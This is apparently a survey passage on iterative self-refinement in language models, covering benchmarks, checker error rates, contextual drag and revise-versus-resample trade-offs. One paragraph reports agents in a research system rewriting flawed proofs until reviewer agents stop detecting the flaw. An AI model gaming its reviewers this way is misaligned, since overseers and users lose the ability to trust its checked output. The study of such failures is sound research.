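*RefineBench* tests whether models from 2024 and 2025 improve their answers when a user simply asks for a better one. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. GPT-4.1 grades every answer against the checklist, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item. Each of the 34 models tested had five turns, for a first answer and up to four revisions. In one version, the model got no guidance and decided when to stop. In the other, feedback after each turn listed the items it had missed.

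| Model | First answer, % passing | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, told what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9 | 25.5 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction version | 20.9 | 19.3 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 16.0 | 17.4 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
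| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Without guidance, the change over five turns ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. This failure differs from GPT-4's on school mathematics in 2023, when GPT-4 had few wrong answers left to fix. GPT-5 failed 725 of these 1,000 problems at first and made a net gain of 16. With so many wrong answers to fix, it would have improved slightly even if it were two and a half times as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one.

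The strict pass mark hides some progress, since an answer that goes from five correct items to nine still fails. It can also hide damage. The benchmark's record of DeepSeek-R1's changes, which appears to count checklist items, implies that 94% of correct items stayed correct through the first revision but only 57% through the second, yet the pass rate hardly moved. CL changed a lot between revisions, so a prediction based on the first would have missed most of the loss. The model also wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first turn. In one example, it spent its third turn confirming that its solution needed no substantive changes.

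The guided scores show that the models can revise their answers when told what is missing. When told about only half of the checklist items, they fixed most of those and made little progress on the rest. But models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item can reveal part of the solution as well as what is missing. The same items also determine the final grade. The difference between the last two columns therefore overstates how much of the difficulty lies in finding errors.

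Reasoning models did slightly better than comparable models without that training, as with the two versions of Qwen3-30B. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when it reasoned more per turn, but its scores barely changed from one turn to the next. The clearest unguided gains were in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0. In science and mathematics, the leading reasoning models' results ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.5.

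### What remains of the 2023 finding

The strongest models in *RefineBench* mostly avoid the harm that Huang and colleagues found, but asking them for a better answer still raises their scores by only a point or two. Smaller open models' scores can still drop a lot, as some did on yes-or-no questions in Zhang's tests.

Competition mathematics is now an exception. *RefineBench* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to the 2024 AIME problems over repeated turns, although it gained only 0.8 points on the paper's own benchmark. The 80-round runs on AIME and DeepSeekMath-V2's revisions of its own proofs also brought gains. Mathematics is where developers can most easily train a model against reliable scores. It is unclear whether that training or the nature of the problems explains the exception, because none of these experiments varies one while holding the other fixed.

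The evidence is weaker for the newest models. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones tested in *RefineBench*, and the gains in *Agent-Reflex* and *Closing the Reflection Gap* depend on external feedback. Even with such feedback, the gains can be small. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026), reflecting on its tools' output greatly changed how an agent worked, but with a fixed number of retries its results improved only modestly.

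## What does outside feedback add?

Outside feedback can serve as the acceptance test for a draft and provide information about what to change. Suppose a test shows that the summing function returns 54 for N = 10 when it should return 55. The failure alone is reason to reject the draft. The total is also exactly 1 too low, which suggests that the function starts counting at 2.

In the equation for repeated rounds, a reliable verdict raises CL to 1, and information about the fault raises CS by making a successful repair more likely. A verdict alone can help, as long as the next attempt has some chance of being right.

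### Tests, compilers, proof checkers, search engines and people

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They show whether the program is right on those inputs and give information about any failures, but a program that passes can still be wrong on other inputs. A compiler or interpreter gives detailed information about code that won't run, for example that the name "num_pizza" is not defined. It is a weak check of correctness, though, because code that runs can still give the wrong answer.

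A proof checker gives a much stronger verdict. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a project in which Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language and the coding agent Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step, then provided a guarantee that neither model could. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not exactly match what mathematicians meant. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) mentions a dispute of this kind over a proof about fluid flow that OpenAI released in September 2026.

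A search engine mainly supplies information. It returns passages, and the model has to decide whether they support its answer. A person can reject a draft, explain how to fix it, or both.

### Puzzles with a perfect checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a checker's verdict from the effect of the other information it gives by varying how much the checker revealed. They gave GPT-4 four kinds of problem, with 100 of each: graph colouring, Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, it has to find a sequence of moves that rearranges some blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of problem with the words disguised. For example, one action is called "succumb".

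An ordinary program can check all of these solutions without knowing a correct one, so this feedback, unlike an oracle label, would be available to someone who needed the answer. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and the model was given all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. For the last column of the table, the model answered the original question up to 15 times without being given its earlier attempts, stopping once the checker passed an answer. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

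| Problem | Single answer | GPT-4 as checker | Program says right or wrong | Program names first error | Program lists all errors | Fresh answers, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

On Game of 24, the model gained 31 points when it was told only whether its answer was correct, and 33 when it got more detailed feedback. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the extra detail made no difference. The number of attempts can't explain the gains, because a majority vote over 15 answers, without a checker, scored only 6, 14, 42 and 4 on the four kinds of problem.

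Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes largely from having enough guesses and a reliable checker, and they see very little difference between the levels of feedback. Blocksworld is a clear exception, because naming the first error there raised the score from 60 to 87, more than half of the total gain of 47 points.

The error messages in Mystery Blocksworld didn't help, even though they were just as precise and the underlying problem was the same. GPT-4 may have been able to use corrections only for familiar actions. Its first plans were also much worse in the disguised version, so fixing one step may have left too many other errors. Information about an error helps only if the model can act on it, but a reliable verdict on whether an answer is correct can help even a model that ignores its feedback.

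### Programs and their tests

A year earlier, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with programs in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. In one task, the model translated 560 functions from C++ to Python, with ten tests for each. In another, it wrote short Python programs for 500 problems from the MBPP set, with three tests for each. In one version of the loop, the model received only the message that its program was wrong. In another, it also received the test results. In a further version, it explained its program line by line before revising it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by three models of the time.

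| Model and task | First program | Model's own verdict | Right or wrong from tests | Test results shown | Test results and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, translation | 80.4 | 83.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| GPT-3.5, translation | 89.1 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4, translation | 77.3 | 78.2 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 |
| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 57.6 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
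| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 |

The bare verdict's share of the gain varied between models. In translation, it accounted for 8.9 points of Codex's 12.1-point gain but only 3.6 of GPT-4's 13.1. Seeing the test results added another 7.9 points for GPT-4. On MBPP, the verdict accounted for most of the gain for Codex and GPT-4 and about half for GPT-3.5.

Detailed feedback may work well for translation errors because the faulty program is often nearly right. Chen and colleagues found that over 30% of the successful repairs involved differences between the two languages. For instance, `7 / 2` gives 3 in C++ but 3.5 in Python. A test result showing that 3 was expected and 3.5 was returned makes the cause fairly obvious, whereas the word "wrong" alone doesn't show where the error is.

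The translation loop had access to all ten of the tests that determined the final score, so its check was as good as an oracle label. The MBPP loop had access to only one of the three tests, so a program could pass it and still fail the others. The smaller gains on MBPP are better evidence about ordinary programming, where tests seldom cover everything.

Running a program can be useful even without a test. In one worked example given to the model, a database query has to find customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". A faulty version looks for single orders with both labels and returns an empty table. The empty result draws attention to the impossible condition, though it doesn't prove that the query is wrong. The next version finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps those in both. On a benchmark of such queries, running the query and explaining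 it raised Codex's accuracy from 81.3% to 84.1%, but GPT-4's only from 73.2% to 73.6%.

### Searching for evidence

Search provides the opposite kind of feedback from the puzzles, because it gives the model information but leaves it to judge its own answer. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 500 questions from each of three sets and then check its answers with Google. For each query, the model received at most 400 characters from the top page. It could revise each answer up to three times, stopping early if the answer stayed the same for two revisions in a row. The researchers repeated the experiment without the search engine, and again with oracle labels so that the model revised only wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted one.

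| Questions | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search | Search and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotPotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |

Letting the model use search added 1.6 to 7.2 points over having it only reread its answer, and correctly telling it whether its answer was right added another 4.0 to 7.6. This second gain is roughly the share of questions on which the model abandoned a right answer even with search results, so it still needed a better test for when to accept a revision.

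Kamoi and colleagues object to this kind of experiment because the model could also have searched before answering. Gou and colleagues tested this with ReAct, a method that mixes searching with reasoning while the model writes its first answer. ReAct scored 52.0 and 63.7 on the first two sets and 39.1 on HotPotQA. On HotPotQA, searching first did almost as well as searching during revision, so most of the gain there seems to come simply from having the search engine. Revising ReAct's answers with further searches raised the first two scores to 60.4 and 75.5 but lowered the HotPotQA score to 37.9.

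An interpreter added less on mathematical word problems. When ChatGPT wrote small programs to solve GSM8K problems, revision raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 77.0% without the interpreter and to 78.2% with it. The interpreter reported errors and showed the number each program produced, but its output didn't show whether that number answered the question.

The largest effect of a tool came in a task where the model had to continue a text without offensive language. A scoring program supplied comments such as "39% toxicity of insult", and the loop stopped once the score fell below 10%. The share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations counted as toxic fell from 19.2% to 4.0% with the scoring program, but rose to 22.3% without it. Because the same program also scored the final texts, the result mainly shows that the model could lower a score it was shown.

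### When the checker is another model

Many tasks have no perfect checker, so the loop relies on a model or on tests written by a model. Such a checker can accept a wrong draft (a wrong pass) or reject a correct one (a false alarm). Stechly and colleagues measured both errors for GPT-4 on their puzzles.

| Problem | Wrong solutions that GPT-4 passed | Right solutions that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|
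| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4's verdicts on graph colouring were correct 72.4% of the time, which sounds useful. But most of the solutions it checked were wrong, and rejecting every one of them would have been correct 76.4% of the time. It rejected 113 of 118 right colourings, often citing connections that didn't exist, which explains how the loop brought accuracy down from 16% to 2%. Blocksworld had far fewer false alarms, and it was the only puzzle on which GPT-4 gained from checking itself. (The Blocksworld rates are less certain than the others, because they imply an overall accuracy of about 82% and the paper reports 71.8%.)

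False alarms do less damage if the loop asks for a fresh draft after each rejection instead of revising the old one, and wrong passes then become the main limit. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, w the chance of a wrong pass and f the chance of a false alarm. Among the drafts that the checker accepts, the share that are right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,(1-f)}{p\,(1-f) + (1-p)\,w}$$

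On Game of 24, GPT-4's first answers were right 5% of the time. With the error rates in the table, only about 29% of accepted answers would be right, however many drafts the model wrote. Removing every false alarm would raise this to 34%, while cutting the wrong-pass rate to 1% would raise it to 81%. When most drafts are wrong, a checker has to be very strict, because even a low wrong-pass rate lets many wrong answers through.

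Requiring a draft to pass several checks rejects more wrong drafts, but only those with errors that the checker sometimes catches. Suppose it never notices the error in 10% of wrong drafts and catches the error in the others 80% of the time. One check passes 28% of wrong drafts. Requiring five passes in a row lowers this to about 10%, and further checks can't bring it below 10%. Repeated checks also reject more correct drafts. If each check wrongly rejects a correct draft 10% of the time, only 59% of correct drafts pass all five.

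A useful checker therefore needs different blind spots from the model that wrote the draft. *RiddleBench* suggests that using a different model may help, since QwQ did better on another model's flawed solutions than on its own. Giving the checker evidence that the writer didn't have, such as a search result, can also make it less likely to repeat the writer's errors.

The tests a model writes for its own code are only partly independent of that code. The interpreter runs the program, but the model supplies the expected results. If the model is asked to sum the integers from 1 to N and misreads this as leaving out N, it may write a function that returns 45 for N = 10, instead of 55, and a test that expects 45. The test then passes because it contains the same mistake as the function. This is one way incorrect code can pass self-written tests, a problem that lowered Reflexion's accuracy on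 MBPP.

### Systems that write, check and revise proofs

Most loops that write proofs in ordinary language use a model as the checker. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a single model for every role, without search or code. The model drafts a solution, then reviews and improves it. The pipeline then prompts the model, in a separate call, to grade the solution strictly without fixing anything. Its report sorts the problems into critical errors and gaps in the justification, and an optional step removes false alarms. The model revises its solution and the grading repeats. The loop accepts a solution only when it passes five times.

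This procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. (The paper gives this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) When MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had earlier asked each model to write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best, Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena also ran the procedure on a 2025 competition for university students, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

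In the baseline on the Olympiad problems, the model already selected among its finished drafts, so the large difference suggests that selection alone wasn't enough. But the difference doesn't measure how much revision added, because the two methods used different prompts and different amounts of computation, and Huang and Yang ran their loop repeatedly until it produced a solution. They also didn't test the loop with any step removed. Some of the gain may come from giving the model more tokens to think with, because Gemini almost always used up its 32,768-token limit on the first draft, and its solutions improved noticeably in the second step, before the grader had seen them.

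The researchers also did not measure how often the grader was wrong. They report from experience that it seldom misses a critical error and that running it a few more times would very likely catch any it missed. But rerunning helps only with errors the grader is able to detect. The same five-pass rule did poorly with a much smaller model in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, so it doesn't make up for a weak grader.

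Research systems have since extended this design. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Google's Aletheia as a loop with a generator, a verifier and a reviser, and reports that it solved six of ten research problems whose solutions had not yet been published. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia also searches the web to check theorems and avoid invented references. These searches give it evidence from outside the model, but they don't settle whether the proof is correct.

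Liu presents OSVerify, a system that concentrates on checking. One agent flags possible errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real, so the first can search aggressively without sending every false alarm to the author. In one case, three leading AI systems, including one that used GPT-6 Astra, reviewed a number theory paper over 12 rounds and found no error. OSVerify found one using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that how a system organises its checks can matter as much as which model it uses. However, this is a single case from a selection made by one of the system's developers, and it does not show how often OSVerify passes a flawed proof or raises a false alarm.

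*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, May 2026) describes Google's system of the same name, which uses several acceptance tests. A coordinating agent divides a research question among other agents, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. An agent can mark code as finished only after the code passes its tests and a reviewer agent accepts both the code and the expected values in the tests. The review guards against the shared mistakes that make self-written tests unreliable. Agents revise each written report until every reviewer approves it or the agent responsible gives up. If the agent gives up, the system warns the user that the work is unfinished.

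The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model underneath it. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel lines of work, the enforced reviews and the tools together, but don't measure their separate effects. The system also had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on model calls. In one combinatorics problem from another test, reviewers found several logical errors that the agents later corrected, so revision clearly contributed to some solutions, but it is unknown how much of the 29-point difference it explains.

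Its reviewers make both kinds of checking error. Sometimes an agent that can't repair a flawed argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw and wrongly pass it. Zheng and colleagues describe this as relatively rare. In other cases the reviewers never agree to approve the work, and the arguments get worse as the revisions continue.

A rejected draft can still be useful to someone who knows how to repair it. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about finite groups. A reviewer agent found a gap in the proof, and the system marked the proof as incorrect. When Lackenby read the draft and the objection, he recognised a clever strategy and saw how to fill the gap. The system then used his correction to write a complete proof.

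## Is it better to revise a draft or to start again?

Someone limited to ten answers from a model can use them for one draft and nine successive revisions, or for ten fresh answers followed by a vote or a check. In terms of local search, revising explores the neighbourhood of one starting point, while resampling is a series of random restarts.

With a reliable check, the comparison is simple. Let p be the chance that a fresh answer to a particular question is right, and suppose the process stops once an answer passes. The chances of success are

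$$P_{\text{fresh}} = 1 - (1-p)^{10}, \qquad P_{\text{chain}} = 1 - (1-p)(1-CS)^{9}$$

A fresh answer is correct with probability p, and a revision of a wrong draft is correct with probability CS. If p is 10%, at least one of ten fresh answers is correct 65% of the time. A first draft followed by nine revisions succeeds 88% of the time if CS is 20%, but only 43% if CS is 5%. Revision is therefore better if the model is more likely to answer correctly after seeing a wrong draft than without one. If each revision also needs a separate call for the critique, its chance of success has to exceed that of two fresh answers, which is 19% here.

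If there is no way to check the ten fresh answers, a vote can pick the most common one. That answer can be right even if p is well below 50%, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, voting also did better than debate between models with the same number of responses.

### Contextual drag

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two chances directly. It tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two sets of general and scientific questions, a test of reasoning about code, and Game of 24. To limit costs, the three commercial models were tested only on the mathematics.

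For each task, they took the three open models with the best scores and kept only the problems on which these models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. This left 10 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and 653 of the 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles. Each model attempted each problem 16 times from scratch and 16 times with one or two of the wrong solutions in its prompt. They instructed the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict on it and then write a correct solution.

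The table shows the percentage of right answers for six of the models.

| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
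| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |

Cheng and colleagues call this effect contextual drag, and report typical losses of 10 to 20 points. The drop was much larger for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 51.88% (83 of 160 answers) to 17.50% (28 of 160). Five attempts with a wrong draft in the prompt produced at least one right answer only 40% of the time, less often than a single fresh attempt.

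GPT-5's score fell from 88.75% to 88.13%, a difference of one answer in 160, and Gemini 3 Pro's didn't change until it was given two wrong drafts. But GPT-5 lost about 6 points on both AIME 2025 and the 2025 problems from HMMT, another competition, so the strongest models in the study were affected too. A few scores rose. With two wrong drafts, Qwen3-8B went from 21.9% to 27.0% on the 2024 HMMT problems.

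Accuracy with one wrong draft measures CS, and accuracy with no draft is the average of p over the same problems. Using the same problems matters because a failed draft is a sign that a problem is hard, so comparing CS with a model's overall accuracy would make revision look worse than it is. On this measure, most of the open models would be more accurate if they discarded a wrong draft and started again.

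The experiment still differs from an ordinary refinement loop because its drafts often came from other models and were all wrong, whereas a loop also revises correct drafts. When Cheng and colleagues mixed correct and wrong drafts, the correct ones generally raised accuracy a lot, although some models still did badly when most of the drafts were wrong.

They therefore also ran GPT-OSS-20B in a real loop, in which each prompt contained the model's own previous answer, right or wrong. Averaged over 16 runs, its accuracy gradually declined over the rounds, while majority voting over independent answers improved steadily with more answers. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, however, the model gained accuracy over 80 rounds of revision.

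### What the model takes from a wrong draft

In Game of 24, researchers can measure how much of a draft is kept in the next answer. A solution is an arithmetic expression, which can be drawn as a tree with the four numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes (adding, deleting or relabelling a point) that turns one tree into the other. For the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 7, a wrong draft might be (7 − 1 − 4) × 6, which equals 12. Changing the first minus sign to a plus gives (7 + 1 − 4) × 6, which equals 24, so the distance is 1.

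Cheng and colleagues found that, in every model they examined, solutions written after a wrong draft were more similar to that draft than solutions written from scratch were. The prompt allowed the model to reuse sound ideas, but removing that permission made little difference. Staying close to a draft can be reasonable, as the example shows, because the right answer may be one change away. But since accuracy also fell, the similarity suggests that the models kept parts of the draft that they should have abandoned.

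One possible explanation is that the models failed to detect that the draft was wrong. To test this, the researchers stated repeatedly in the prompt that the draft's final answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. These warnings didn't restore accuracy in most cases, but their effect varied greatly. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5% and GPT-OSS-120B fell further, from 43.8% to 25.0%. Nemotron-32B rose from 67.5% to 76.9%, recovering more than half of its loss. On Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B recovered almost completely, from 41.6% to 74.4%.

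The main exception was MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice general knowledge questions. Five of the six models in this test did better on it with a draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. The label also rules out one of the options, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the label didn't restore accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

Some models were much less accurate when revising a wrong draft than when starting from scratch, even when they recognised for themselves that the draft was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B reached the right answer in only 28.5% of the responses where it had correctly judged the AIME 2024 draft to be wrong, compared with 51.9% from scratch. Nemotron-7B reached it in 76.0% of such responses, compared with 67.5% from scratch, but this comparison favours the model because it leaves out every response in which it failed to recognise that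 the draft was wrong.

### Two partial remedies

Cheng and colleagues first tried cleaning up the drafts before the model used them. The model either revised each draft or filtered it to keep only the steps that fitted a strategy it had written without seeing the draft. On GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B scored 26.7% with uncleaned drafts, 43.7% with filtered drafts and the same final prompt, and 47.0% from scratch. Filtering helped much less on the 2025 HMMT problems, where the model scored 42.3% with uncleaned drafts, 45.8% with filtered ones and 58.6% from scratch.

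Cleaning a draft at least doubles the compute needed, a serious drawback when a fresh answer takes less compute and is often at least as likely to be right. Cleaning makes more sense when it gives better results than starting again, as it did for Nemotron-32B on the same HMMT problems (92.0% against 80.4%).

The other remedy was to train GPT-OSS-20B to start again. The researchers built 40,000 examples in which the model finds an error in a draft and then solves the problem without referring to the draft, and 40,000 in which it confirms that a draft is correct and reuses the answer. After this training, the model's accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three competition sets. It also became worse at using correct drafts, because it discarded some of them too.

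### Repairing a program or writing another

Programs are a fairer test of revision because unit tests can both check an answer and give some information about the fault. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, a small open model, on problems from HumanEval and the harder APPS. When a program failed, the model received the error message or a failing test, explained the fault and wrote a repair. For comparison, the same model also wrote an equal number of fresh programs, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed.

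Repair helped GPT-4 more when it started from many drafts. With ten drafts and one repair of each, it solved 1.05 times as many APPS problems as it did with 20 fresh programs. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh programs. The best mixture of drafts and repairs gained about 8% over fresh programs alone. GPT-3.5 improved only marginally on APPS, and only with many drafts. Olausson and colleagues conclude that varied starting points matter more than repeated repairs, because having more drafts makes it more likely that at least one is close to a working program.

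Counting only the number of programs slightly favours repair, because it leaves out the explanations the models also write. When the researchers counted all the text the models wrote, the overall trends were the same.

They also found that the chances of repairing a program and of writing a correct one from scratch tend to rise together. When a problem is easy, its drafts are easy to fix, but a fresh attempt is also likely to work. In the notation above, CS and p both rise, so it is hard to predict which will be larger.

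Better explanations raised CS without changing p. When programmers explained the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, 52.6% of its repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 wrote the explanations. GPT-4 gave 32 obviously inaccurate explanations out of 80, and the programmers gave 7 out of 80. The programmers sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

More recent models seem to be better at repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compares repair with resampling for four models on HumanEval. Repair matched or beat resampling for the three stronger models, but resampling solved more problems for the fourth, which has 8 billion parameters. Repair used 11% to 54% less text across all four. HumanEval is easy by current standards, so these results may not carry over to larger programs.

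### How difficulty changes the choice

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for mathematics, using Google's PaLM 2. Prompting alone had not made the model revise well, so they fine-tuned it on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. After that, its accuracy rose gradually along chains of up to 64 revisions. However, the training sequences never included another attempt after a right answer, and the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore chose among all the answers in the chain, by vote or with a trained verifier, instead of returning the last one.

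For the same number of answers, revising in sequence then narrowly beat sampling in parallel. Snell and colleagues also sorted the 500 test problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them. With a budget of 128 answers, a single long chain of revisions worked best on easier problems, while harder ones needed several shorter chains, which combine restarts with revision. The researchers suggest that parallel sampling searches globally over different approaches, whereas revision searches locally, improving an answer already on the right track.

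Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched plain parallel sampling with as few as a quarter as many answers, for example 64 instead of 256. These figures exclude the 2,048 answers per problem that the researchers used to estimate difficulty.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't by itself make long chains of revision the better choice. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compares up to 40 rounds of revision with ten answers sampled in parallel, using QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. For the same amount of text, parallel sampling produced at least one right answer on more problems. Revision also takes more computation per word, because the model has to process a longer context.

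But resampling takes many attempts when the model is rarely right. If each attempt has a small chance p of being right, the model needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of at least one right answer, which is about 69 if p is 1% and 690 if p is 0.1%. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that parallel methods plateau once they have solved the easier problems, and that further progress requires more work on individual answers. For example, the model in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* solved the pentagon problem only through repeated revision.

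### Recombining several drafts

Two methods from 2025 start with many independent drafts and then let the model use parts of several at once. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, borrow the idea from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidates and combine them to make new ones. Their procedure, Recursive Self-Aggregation, works as follows:

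1. The model writes N independent solutions.
2. For each of N new solutions, the program picks K of the current ones at random.
3. The model reads the problem and those K solutions and writes an improved one.
4. The N new solutions replace the old population, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. After T rounds, the program returns a solution picked at random from the population, or takes a vote.

When N and K are both 1, the method is ordinary self-refinement. It has no explicit acceptance test, so it relies on the model to identify the sound parts of the solutions it is given.

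Venkatraman and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. They ran majority voting on the same number of answers, 160, but ran self-refinement for only ten steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Programming | Logic games | Graduate-level knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 53.9 | 41.9 |
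| Self-refinement, ten steps | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority voting, 160 answers | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 65.2 | 48.2 |
| Combining four solutions once | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 65.2 | 45.9 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 69.0 | 47.4 |

The new method did best everywhere except on the knowledge questions. Its lead over voting is good evidence that recombining solutions helps, although each of its calls also has to process four earlier solutions, so the total computation isn't quite equal. Its lead over self-refinement is weaker evidence, because the new method used about 16 times as many answers. Self-refinement beat voting on the HMMT problems with far fewer answers, but by little more than one problem out of 30.

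Most of the benefit seems to come from spreading correct answers that the population already contains. The share of mathematics problems with at least one correct solution in the population stayed fairly stable from round to round, while average accuracy rose towards it. A larger population raises this limit but needs more rounds, or larger groups, for good solutions to spread. Increasing the group size, K, helped most when it went from one solution to two. This fits the finding on contextual drag that correct drafts help, since a model that reads several drafts is less likely to see only wrong ones.

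*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Lovish Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method, Parallel-Distill-Refine. In each round, the model writes several drafts in parallel, then condenses them into a short summary of their agreements, contradictions and useful results. The next round's drafts start from only the problem and this summary or, in some versions, the problem and a few selected drafts. The last round produces a single answer. Because the model never rereads the full history, its prompt stays short.

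The researchers compared Parallel-Distill-Refine with a single long chain of thought and with repeated revision of one solution. On AIME 2024, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% with the long chain, 81.5% with repeated revision and 86.7% with Parallel-Distill-Refine. All three methods had the same "sequential budget", which roughly measures how long the user waits. It includes the text on the path to the final answer but not the parallel drafts that Parallel-Distill-Refine discards.

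When all the text is counted, however, the two methods scored almost the same with 442,000 tokens: 90.4% for 17 rounds of ordinary revision and 90.6% for Parallel-Distill-Refine. Parallel-Distill-Refine needed only 172,000 tokens in sequence, so it saved time but not computation. Across all the settings tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary revision gave the best accuracy for a given total number of tokens.

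This method is also vulnerable to contextual drag. When the researchers passed on only wrong drafts, accuracy fell sharply, and more for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy also depended on how the drafts were condensed. On AIME 2025, with the largest budget, o3-mini scored 83.5% when it wrote a summary of its drafts and 72.1% when it received two drafts picked at random.

Training can improve results with both methods. With Parallel-Distill-Refine, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 75.8% to 80.8% after further reinforcement learning that included the summarising step. Venkatraman and colleagues found that Recursive Self-Aggregation became less accurate on four of five tasks after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only direct answers, but more accurate on four of the five when training included combining solutions.

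### When revision wins

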